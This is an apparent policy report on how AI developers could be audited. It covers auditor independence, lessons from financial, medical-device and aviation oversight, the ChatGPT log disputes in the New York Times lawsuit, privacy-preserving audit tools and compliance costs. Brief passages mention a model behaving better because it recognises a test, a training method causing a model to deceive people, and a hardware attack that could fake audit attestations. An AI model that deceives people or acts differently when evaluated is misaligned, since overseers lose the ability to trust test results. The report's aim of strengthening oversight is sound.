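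The sharp fall in deficient audits in 2025 is hard to interpret. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, EY's deficient audits dropped from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64 in one year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a combined deficiency rate of 17%, and criticizes the PCAOB for not explaining the extra improvement.

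The falling deficiency rate could mean that the firms became much better or that the inspectors became more lenient. The PCAOB itself was changing at the time. Its chair was forced out in July 2025, and its disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 that year while penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Its budget has also shrunk (Ellis, 2026), and its new chair plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). These changes don't prove that inspectors lowered their standards, but they make the falling deficiency rate weaker evidence that audits improved.

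Audit firms have also cheated the inspectors. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained secret lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, which let it improve the files beforehand. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. It sold them around the world until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland gave notice before each of its eight visits between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

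TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records. Invoices might have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

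EU rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act doesn't expressly require such visits.

Boeing's checkers had much better access. The FAA lets some Boeing employees certify parts of aircraft on its behalf. They helped certify the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

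In 2020, a US House committee reported that some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew that a pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and had called the result catastrophic. These employees hadn't told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress later required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

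### Which remedies would suit AI?

Accreditation tests whether an auditor is competent. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. Brundage and colleagues also want a programme for frontier AI auditors, with certificates at several levels. This would help exclude firms that don't understand the technology. But Gujarat's dishonest auditors had certificates, and TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated body, so accreditation is unlikely to be enough when a competent auditor has a reason to overlook problems.

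Rotation has a similar weakness, because a developer that has to change auditors can choose another lenient one. Gujarat's three-year limit was already in force when auditors there were inventing readings. A new auditor can review its predecessor's work, and in Illinois it can read the previous year's unredacted report. But it has little to gain from showing that its predecessor was too generous, because the same developer hired it.

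Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also use Gujarat's back-checks. In the earlier example, an auditor examined 59 changes to a developer's safety filters. If the auditor had wrongly recorded six changes as approved, an inspector who repeated 12 of the 59 checks, about 20%, would have a 76% chance of finding at least one error, but the chance would be only 20% if the auditor had misrecorded one change.

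Back-checks work best on facts that a second person can verify, such as whether an approval came before a launch. They would be less useful for judging whether a safeguard was "appropriate", because two honest auditors could disagree. The inspector could also do them only if the developer had kept the original records.

Having a public body assign the auditor would address the conflict of interest more directly than certification or rotation, and the Gujarat results support it more strongly. The conflict may be worse in AI because there are so few clients. An auditor that works for four frontier developers could lose a quarter of its income from that work by upsetting one of them.

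However, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all doing fairly standard measurements. A frontier AI auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems, and only a few firms may be qualified. If most of those have worked for the developer before, there would be almost no firms left to draw from at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they have a lot to learn about a client. A public body could also choose the auditor without a lottery and pay it from a charge on all developers, which would at least stop a developer from dismissing an auditor it disliked.

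California's proposed ASSURE Act (AB 1) would have the state assign evaluators to work inside the company. Evaluators who are there every day would be harder to fool than auditors who announce their visits, as TÜV Rheinland's did, but they could also become too close to the company's staff. Boeing's case is only a partial warning, because its checkers were Boeing employees and California's would be assigned by the state. It would still matter who pays the evaluators and whether they hope to join the developer afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors.

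### Are there enough auditors?

Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, and critics doubt that anyone will be ready to do the audits. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026), an opinion article by two founders of an AI assurance company, says the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms and specialist evaluators each have only part of the expertise, and many of the evaluators have research relationships with the developers they would audit.

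The article says the law forbids auditors with such relationships. That overstates the law, which bars a "financial interest", because a research partnership might not create one. The founders would also benefit from demand for a new profession. But their main point is reasonable, since Illinois has no licence for AI auditors and no board to discipline them. The trade association NetChoice went further in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), arguing that auditors couldn't feasibly meet the requirement.

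*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the law itself will encourage people to develop the needed expertise and standards, and that they have until 2028 to do so. It adds that checking whether a developer follows its own framework is a fairly modest task.

Experience elsewhere suggests the reply is right about the supply of auditors. When the EU began requiring platform audits, large accounting firms took on most of the work. In Gujarat, the 1996 requirement led dozens of firms to offer pollution audits. But many competed by selling reports for less than it cost to take the measurements, and that changed only when someone other than the audited company chose the auditor, paid a realistic fee and checked the results.

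## How can auditors see records without exposing secrets or private data?

Companies usually cite trade secrets, users' privacy and security as reasons for limiting what an auditor can see. All three are often called "confidentiality", but they protect different people, and a safeguard that works for one may not help with another.

| Reason | Harm feared | Who would suffer | Records most likely to cause it |
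|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A rival copies a method that was expensive to develop | The company | Training methods, data mixtures, model architecture |
| Privacy | Strangers read about users' health, work or relationships | Users | Chat logs, CVs, personal data in training sets |
| Security | An attacker steals the model or learns to get past its safeguards | Anyone the attacker targets | Weights, successful jailbreaks, settings of filters and monitors |

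Removing names from chat logs protects users but not trade secrets. Auditors can promise not to work for a company's rivals, which helps protect its trade secrets unless hackers break into the auditors' computers. A company can choose to reveal its own secrets, but the decision to share its users' private conversations isn't the company's alone.

Charnock and colleagues note that an auditor who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words might work out parts of its architecture, and that one with access to a version without safety training could misuse it. Goyal and colleagues add that people can use ordinary queries to copy a model's abilities or extract some of its training data. But customers can already send ordinary queries to a released model, so letting an auditor do the same adds little risk.

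Many compliance records contain little sensitive information. For example, the date of a safety test, the hash of the released model and the signature on an approval would be of little use to a rival or an attacker.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT's logs so they could see how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that the logs contained private conversations of people unconnected to the case. Giving logs to an opponent in a lawsuit is more worrying than giving them to an auditor, but the court had to decide which logs to keep, how many to hand over, and in what form, and an audit would raise the same questions.

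The first dispute was over whether OpenAI had to keep the logs. In January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order their "wholesale preservation" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). But on 13 May she ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, including chats that users had chosen to delete.

In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If he was right, a sample of the remaining chats would understate the infringement. But the order also required OpenAI to keep the chats that everyone else deleted. OpenAI no longer had to save new chats after 26 September 2025, but it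 had to keep those it had already saved.

The second dispute was about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The news organisations later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI picked these at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024.

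OpenAI then proposed to search the conversations itself and hand over only those involving the news organisations. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that she had adequately weighed users' privacy, given the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order protecting the material.

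OpenAI's search would have exposed far fewer users, but its opponents would have had to trust the search. A neutral expert could have run the search instead, then read a random sample of the remaining conversations to estimate how many relevant ones it had missed. An auditor could use the same method.

### Too much redaction, and too little

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions to it. Wang said this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable", according to a court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026). OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January, a week before the main evidence-gathering period ended. The news organisations say even this version hid many of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles.

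Light redaction, by contrast, can leave people identifiable. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with users' names replaced by numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. A long conversation with a chatbot could reveal at least as much, even without a name.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. They brought the total, including the original sample, to 108 million conversations, more than five times the number OpenAI had proposed.

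In July the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs when it already had both the tools to search them and 78 million de-identified conversations collected by June 2023. They also allege that it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, and so had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August the company accused its opponents of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*).

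OpenAI's list of developments in the case, which runs to 30 October, includes no ruling on the penalties. The court had also not yet decided whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

If the allegation about the 78 million conversations is true, OpenAI had a less intrusive form of the evidence before the lawsuit began. An auditor should therefore start by asking which searches a company has already run and which de-identified copies it holds.

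### European limits on keeping personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, a principle called storage limitation. The principle doesn't set a number of days. A company has a clear reason to keep a log for the six months the AI Act requires, but would find it much harder to justify keeping the same log for ten years in case an auditor asked for it. Legislators who want longer retention could help companies by stating the period and the purpose in the law.

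People can ask a company to erase their data, but the GDPR makes exceptions for data that EU or national law requires the company to keep and for data needed in legal claims. A rejected job applicant therefore couldn't make an employer delete a log while the AI Act still required the employer to keep it. A US court order doesn't by itself count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so a company that received one covering European users would need another justification, such as defending itself in the lawsuit.

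Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the hash chain. To erase data without breaking the chain, a company can encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and calculate the hashes from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the company destroys the key. Nobody can then read the entries, but an auditor can still check that the chain is intact. This works only if no copy of the key or the original text survives.

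Companies can also keep different parts of a log for different periods. An employer could delete a CV after a year but keep the model version, score, time and reviewer's name for longer, so an auditor could still check whether a human reviewed each rejection. These fields would still count as personal data as long as the employer could link them to the applicant.

### Contracts that leave no logs

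Businesses can buy AI services under "zero data retention" contracts, in which the AI company agrees not to store prompts or answers after replying. This protects privacy better than redaction because there is no stored text to leak. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger makes a similar argument about ChatGPT, saying that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with".

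Under a zero-retention contract, an auditor who visits the AI company will find no conversations to examine. The customer may have its own copy, but only if it set up logging. The AI Act requires a business using a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls, so such a contract makes the business's own logging more important.

If the contract allowed it, the AI company could still record each request's time, size and model version, and whether a safety filter stopped it. An auditor could use these records to check that the filter was on all year, then send test requests to see whether it worked.

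### Confidentiality duties and partial disclosure

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities, notified bodies and others who help apply the law to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work. They must also protect the data against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it. An authority that deletes evidence too early might be unable to defend its finding if a company challenges it, so authorities should treat evidence as needed until the time allowed for a challenge has passed.

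Confidentiality duties work best against deliberate disclosure by people who could lose their jobs or face a lawsuit. They are less useful against theft, so companies also restrict how an auditor sees the material. Charnock and colleagues list measures from other industries, including screening staff, having auditors read documents on site with an escort, and giving them temporary accounts that open only the files they need. The company can also log what an auditor opens.

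That log is also useful when an auditor can't copy documents, a restriction Illinois's AI law lets developers impose. The auditor could record each file's hash and ask the company to keep the originals under seal. An inspector who later doubted the audit could open the sealed files and use the hashes to confirm that they were the ones the auditor had read.

An auditor can also write reports at several levels of detail. The public might read that testers found a way past a model's weapons filter and that the company hadn't fixed the flaw after two months. The regulator would get the test results, and only the engineers repairing the filter would need the exact prompts. Air accident investigators do something similar with cockpit recordings.

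For each redaction, the company should have to say which of the three interests the redaction protects and when it will expire. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish the details, and a similar limit could suit many jailbreaks. A training method might remain valuable to rivals for longer, and personal details may never become safe to publish.

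### Who decides what independent reviewers publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks, quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

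The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. One person told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information.

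The fear of rivals is reasonable, because evaluators who move between companies may reveal useful knowledge without meaning to, even if they never copy a file. But the proposed measures have drawbacks. Employees may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. And if the ban applied to a whole organisation instead of individual staff, an evaluator could end up relying on one developer for most of its income.

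Neither measure requires the company to control the findings. The company could ask for particular passages to be removed, and a neutral person could settle disagreements. The evaluator could keep the right to publish its overall conclusion and to say whether the cuts had removed anything important, as METR did after its investigation at OpenAI.

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, an unusual training method might be both a company's main advantage and the reason its model deceives people. The public report might have to leave out the method, but an auditor who couldn't see it might miss the cause of the deception.

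### Secure research environments

In a secure research environment, the auditor examines records on computers where someone else controls what the auditor can take out. OpenAI set up a simple version for the copyright case. In September 2024, it told the court that it couldn't search its training data efficiently, and offered its opponents a room in San Francisco with laptops so they could search the data themselves.

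The News Plaintiffs describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software. In November 2024 they lost search results stored on one machine, which they say OpenAI's engineers erased. OpenAI replies that the Times requested a change to the machine's setup, that this change wiped a temporary drive the Times was using incorrectly, and that the searches only had to be run again. Either way, the investigators depended on OpenAI's technicians. In a mandatory audit, a neutral host could run the machines and back up the auditor's work.

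The environment also needs an index of the records it holds. In May 2026, OpenAI said that the 78 million conversations had been available for inspection there for over a year, but its opponents said they hadn't known. OpenAI had also told them that it had no document explaining every field in its conversation logs.

A stricter design never shows the auditor individual records. Researchers study English patients' medical records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. They write their analysis using dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. An auditor could use a similar system to count how often a chatbot answered dangerous questions, without reading anyone's conversation.

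Counts can still reveal private facts. If 1,204 users asked about a disease, and the count falls to 1,203 when the auditor excludes one person, the auditor learns that this person asked about it. The system can prevent this by adding a small random number to each result. An error of about five makes little difference to a count of 1,204, but it hides whether any one person is included. The auditor could average out the randomness by repeating a query, so the system also has to limit the number of queries.

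### Audits inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Schnabl and colleagues (2025) used this in *Attestable Audits*, a design for testing a model when the developer wants to hide the weights and the auditor wants to hide the questions. The process works roughly like this:

1. Both sides agree on a test program and note its hash.
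2. The developer supplies the weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the questions.
3. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. Each side checks the attestation, then releases the key that unlocks its material inside the sealed area.
5. The program runs the test and releases the score, with the fingerprints of the program, the model and the questions.

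The result shows what score a particular model got on a particular test. If the public version also runs on protected hardware, users can check that its fingerprint matches that of the tested model. This would catch a developer that gave the auditor a safer model than it gave its customers, but not a model that behaves better because it recognises the test.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran typical audit tests on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. Speed is probably not the main obstacle to testing larger models. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all. A practical difficulty with sealed environments of this kind, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that all the parties have to be online at the same time.

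Both sides still have to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data travelling between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys used to sign attestations, and an attacker with such a key could fake the proof of an audit. A developer has physical access to the machines in its own data centre, so a regulator should have the audit run somewhere else.

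### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it. The prover turns the calculation into a huge set of equations, then produces a short proof that they know hidden values, including the private data, that satisfy all the equations.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) applied this to AI audits in a system called ZKAudit:

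1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its training data and another of its model's weights.
2. It publishes a proof that training on that data produced those weights.
3. An auditor asks a question, such as whether the data contains a certain photograph.
4. The developer works out the answer privately and publishes it with a second proof that it used the fingerprinted data.

The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware or see the data or weights, but the developer has to reveal the model's architecture. The system worked on simple recommender systems and image classifiers, which are tiny compared with a frontier model.

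Other experiments show how far the cost has to fall. Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving that training was done correctly, needed 15 minutes for each training step of a model with 10 million parameters. The example model from earlier has 40,000 times as many active parameters and would need a great many steps. Proving that a trained model gave a certain output is easier. A system called zkLLM, also from 2024, could do this for one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions would take about 250 hours even if each needed only one run:

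1,000 × 15 minutes = 15,000 minutes = 250 hours

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that privacy-preserving tools would probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies could rely on them at scale.

The method may become practical for a company's records before it does for its models. A developer could prove that all 1,200 filter changes in a log were approved beforehand using only 1,200 comparisons of dates, without revealing what any of the changes did. But like a hash chain, the proof couldn't show that the log was complete or that the approvals were genuine.

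### When secrecy is a good reason to refuse

A company has strong reasons not to let an auditor take away a copy of its weights. Anyone who stole the copy could run the model without the company's safeguards, and the auditor can run nearly every test on the company's premises or through a controlled connection. Some tests may not require the weights, because more queries can partly make up for less access. A company also has strong reasons not to publish a working jailbreak or conversations that could identify people.

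A company that objects to one form of disclosure should have to offer another that still lets the auditor find a breach. If an auditor asks for chat logs to check whether the company's filter was on, a list of times and filter settings should be enough. To check whether the chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves, somebody has to read conversations. The company could then provide a small random sample, with names removed, for a few screened people to read on site.

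A company's case for secrecy is weakest when it wants to keep a record from everyone outside the company, including people with a legal duty of confidentiality. Rivals can't copy a method that only a regulator's staff have seen, unless someone leaks it. That risk has to be weighed against the chance that the record shows the company broke the rules.

Someone independent has to do that weighing. When parties to a US lawsuit disagree about a secret document, the judge can read it privately and decide how much the other side may see. Illinois's audit law has no similar procedure.

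## What do records and audits cost, and who pays?

Storing AI records is usually cheap compared with producing and reading them. Companies also pay for engineering work, staff time, the auditor's fee and any delay to a release. Nobody has yet paid for an audit under the Illinois law, so the best figures come from forecasts for the EU's AI Act and from two decades of financial regulation. Companies initially pay most of these costs and can pass some on to customers.

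### Storing the logs

Suppose a chatbot company handles one billion interactions a day and keeps 5 kilobytes of text and identifiers for each. Over six months, the AI Act's minimum period for high-risk systems, it would accumulate:

1 billion × 5 kilobytes = 5 terabytes a day

5 terabytes × 182 days = 910 terabytes

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing these logs would cost about $18,000 a month. A backup would double the bill, and a search index would add more.

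Agents produce much longer records. If 1% of the interactions were agent tasks, each with a trace of 500,000 tokens (about 2 megabytes of text), the traces would add 20 terabytes a day and raise the monthly bill to about $91,000. Screenshots and copies of files would increase the bill further.

### Producing and reading them

Storing one of those traces for six months costs less than a tenth of a cent. Reading its roughly 375,000 words at 250 words a minute would take a person 25 hours, which would cost $1,250 at $50 an hour. Ordinary chats are shorter, but there are far more of them. If staff reviewed one chat in every 100,000 and spent two minutes on each, the work would take 333 hours a day and cost about $500,000 a month, 27 times as much as storing all the chats.

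AI models can do much of this reading, as one did in METR's OpenAI investigation, but people still have to check their work.

Keeping records longer raises storage costs but doesn't require anyone to read more of them. Keeping the chats for two years instead of six months would cost about $73,000 a month. For a company that size, privacy is a better argument than cost against long retention.

Some records are expensive to produce. Liu and Sharma's training record added 19% overhead in tests on models much smaller than the earlier example model. At the same rate, it would add about $25 million to the example model's assumed training cost. Zero-knowledge proofs would cost far more.

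Delaying a release can also cost more than the audit. If a new model would earn $1 million a day in profit, waiting four weeks for an outside assessment would postpone $28 million in profit. The developer would lose some of that if customers went to a rival. The Illinois audit is annual and doesn't have to delay a release, but an EU conformity assessment must come before sale.

### Estimates for the EU's AI Act

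The most detailed forecast comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission. They estimated the cost of complying with the planned law for a hypothetical AI system worth €170,000. They counted the minutes staff would spend on each of five requirements and valued the time at €32 an hour. Documentation and record-keeping would take 2,231 minutes, or about 37 hours, and cost €1,190. All five requirements together would cost €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value. The largest item was a fifth of an employee's time for supervision, at €12,800.

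Some of these assumptions look low. A specialist engineer or lawyer would usually cost much more than €32 an hour, and at €100 an hour the documentation alone would cost about €3,700. The study also lists "additional legal advice", but the other items add up to €29,277, so the total apparently includes nothing for that advice.

The total for the whole EU depends mainly on how many systems the law covers and how much of the work companies already do. These are the study's higher estimates, added up for 2021 to 2025:

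| Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| The rules cover all AI systems, and companies do none of the work already | €31.3 billion |
| The rules cover all AI systems, and companies do some of the work already | €24.2 billion |
| The rules cover 10% of AI systems, and companies do some of the work already | €2.4 billion |

In 2021 Mueller, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, warned that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the research institute that led the study, said this figure wrongly applied the cost to every AI system and ignored what companies already did. CEPS was right on both points, although the 10% share of AI systems expected to bear the cost was itself an assumption. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

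The critics had a better argument about quality management systems, which the €29,277 doesn't include. CEPS estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment on the grounds that most companies making AI systems already had such a system. Haataja and Bryson note in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the Commission excluded some of the CEPS study's cost categories, so the study and the Commission's assessment are best treated as separate sources.

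Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would cut the profit of an average small or medium-sized company by 40%. He assumed a profit of €1 million, so the cost would be about €400,000, roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. In later years, maintenance would take about 7% of the same profit, which is still substantial but applies only to companies that provide high-risk systems.

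The EU's 2026 amendment was meant to reduce these costs. When the Commission proposed it, simpler documentation was expected to save small and mid-sized companies at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 study, which put the entire cost for high-risk systems at €347 million to €726 million in 2025 and attributed only 4% of the cost per system to documentation. The €225 million may include savings on quality management, which the proposal also simplified for these companies, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, but it covers the whole package of digital reforms.

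US state legislatures usually estimate what a bill will cost the government, not the companies it regulates. This may be why the Illinois audit has no comparable official forecast.

### What companies pay under Sarbanes-Oxley

Audit costs have been measured under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act requires every US listed company to assess the controls behind its accounts each year, and larger companies must also have an auditor check that assessment. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that outgrew their exemption from the auditor's check. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost the exemption. The sample wasn't representative of all listed companies, but other studies also found increases.

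Companies' own work is a large part of the cost. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with a single location spent an average of about $700,000 on internal compliance. Companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. The largest companies therefore spent more in total but much less per dollar of revenue.

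From the start, audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost small companies far more relative to revenue than large ones. Median audit fees were $1.14 per $100 of revenue for the smallest listed companies and 13 cents for the largest, according to 2006 GAO figures reported in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*.

Politicians and companies often quote higher figures than GAO's median. At a 2025 hearing, Representative Ann Wagner said the auditor's check could cost small companies more than $1 million a year (Ho, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*). One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would cost it $900,000, including $400,000 of internal costs, some one-off. These figures may be accurate for some companies but not typical.

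Audits can also take more time and become more expensive over the years. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the audit regulator, the PCAOB, whose officials replied that the relevant standards hadn't changed since 2007. If an Illinois AI audit cost $3 million, it would equal 0.6% of the revenue of a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold.

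Researchers can study audit fees in the US because listed companies disclose them. No comparable public dataset exists for the audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms pay for these audits and, according to the Council of the EU, also pay the European Commission an annual supervision fee.

### The audit trail that cost eight times its forecast

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. The SEC ordered exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, to create it after the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped nearly $1 trillion off share prices in minutes. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost at most $65 million to build. By the end of 2022 the exchanges and FINRA had spent $518 million, and the system was still incomplete, according to Judge Brasher's opinion in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and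 Exchange Commission* (2025).

Running costs also far exceeded the forecast. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) compares an original estimate of $55.8 million a year with a 2025 budget first set at $249 million and later cut to $188 million. The SEC attributes the overrun largely to growth in trading. The database took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024.

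Engineers kept cloud fees at about $135 million a year during that growth, so the cost per million events fell from $1.25 to $0.88. At the lower rate, recording one billion chatbot interactions a day would cost about $320,000 a year, about 50% more than storing the chats alone. This estimate is rough because a conversation contains more text than a trading event and wouldn't need the same processing. A law that requires a record of every agent action could become much more expensive as people use more agents, even if each record gets cheaper.

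The audit trail also led to a long fight over who should pay. The exchanges and FINRA controlled the spending, while brokers had only an advisory role. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges and FINRA pass all their costs on to brokers. The court threw out the plan in July 2025 because the SEC hadn't justified letting them pass on all the costs or updated its 2016 cost analysis.

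CAT LLC, which runs the database, then had to plan for 2026 without fee income. Its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) forecast that spending would be $156 million, including $82 million for cloud hosting and $8.5 million for lawyers, and that the available reserves would run out by the end of September. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The trade group and trading firm that won the first case have also challenged this order, and Berry and Coleman (2026) support them in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*.

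In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail and paying for it with money from Congress. The plan would cut annual costs by more than $100 million, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

Earlier savings came partly from keeping less data. The system no longer collects customers' names, addresses and dates of birth, which protects privacy and saves an estimated $7 million to $9 million a year. Under changes approved in March, it will also delete data more than three years old, according to A-Team Insight. Deleting that data, along with slower processing deadlines and other cuts, should save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. An investigator looking into a four-year-old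 scheme would then have to rely on brokers' and exchanges' own records, if they still had them.

A public body that assigned AI auditors and charged developers for them could face the same kind of dispute. Developers would object to paying for decisions they didn't control, but giving them control of the budget would let them weaken the audits. Legislators could have an independent body approve the budget and require it to publish a new forecast once the first bills arrive.

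### Relief for small companies

Small companies pay more relative to their revenue because much of the work doesn't shrink with the business. A company has to learn the rules, write the procedures and build the logging system whether its product has a thousand users or a million. A €330,000 quality management system would take 16.5% of a year's revenue at a company with sales of €2 million, but less than 0.2% at one with sales of €200 million.

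Legislators can exempt companies below a threshold, as Illinois does, or give them simpler forms, as the EU does. An exemption saves more money, but a small company's product can still cause serious harm, and nobody outside the company might check it. A simpler form keeps some evidence, though its value depends on which fields remain. An auditor can manage without a long description of the company's organisation, but test results could be useless if the form doesn't record which version of the model was tested.

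Evidence on what the Sarbanes-Oxley exemption has cost investors is mixed. Exempt companies issued 62% of all restatements (corrections to published accounts) in 2023, but small companies differ in other ways, so the exemption may not be the cause. The SEC found that about 2.5% of the smaller exempt companies made a serious correction each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had the auditor's check. Newly listed "emerging growth" companies, which are also exempt, had a rate of 4%.

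Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies exempt from outside audits of their internal controls must still assess those controls themselves. The same approach would be a sensible model for AI. A small developer could keep version records, test logs and approvals without paying for an annual audit, and an investigator would have evidence to examine if something went wrong.

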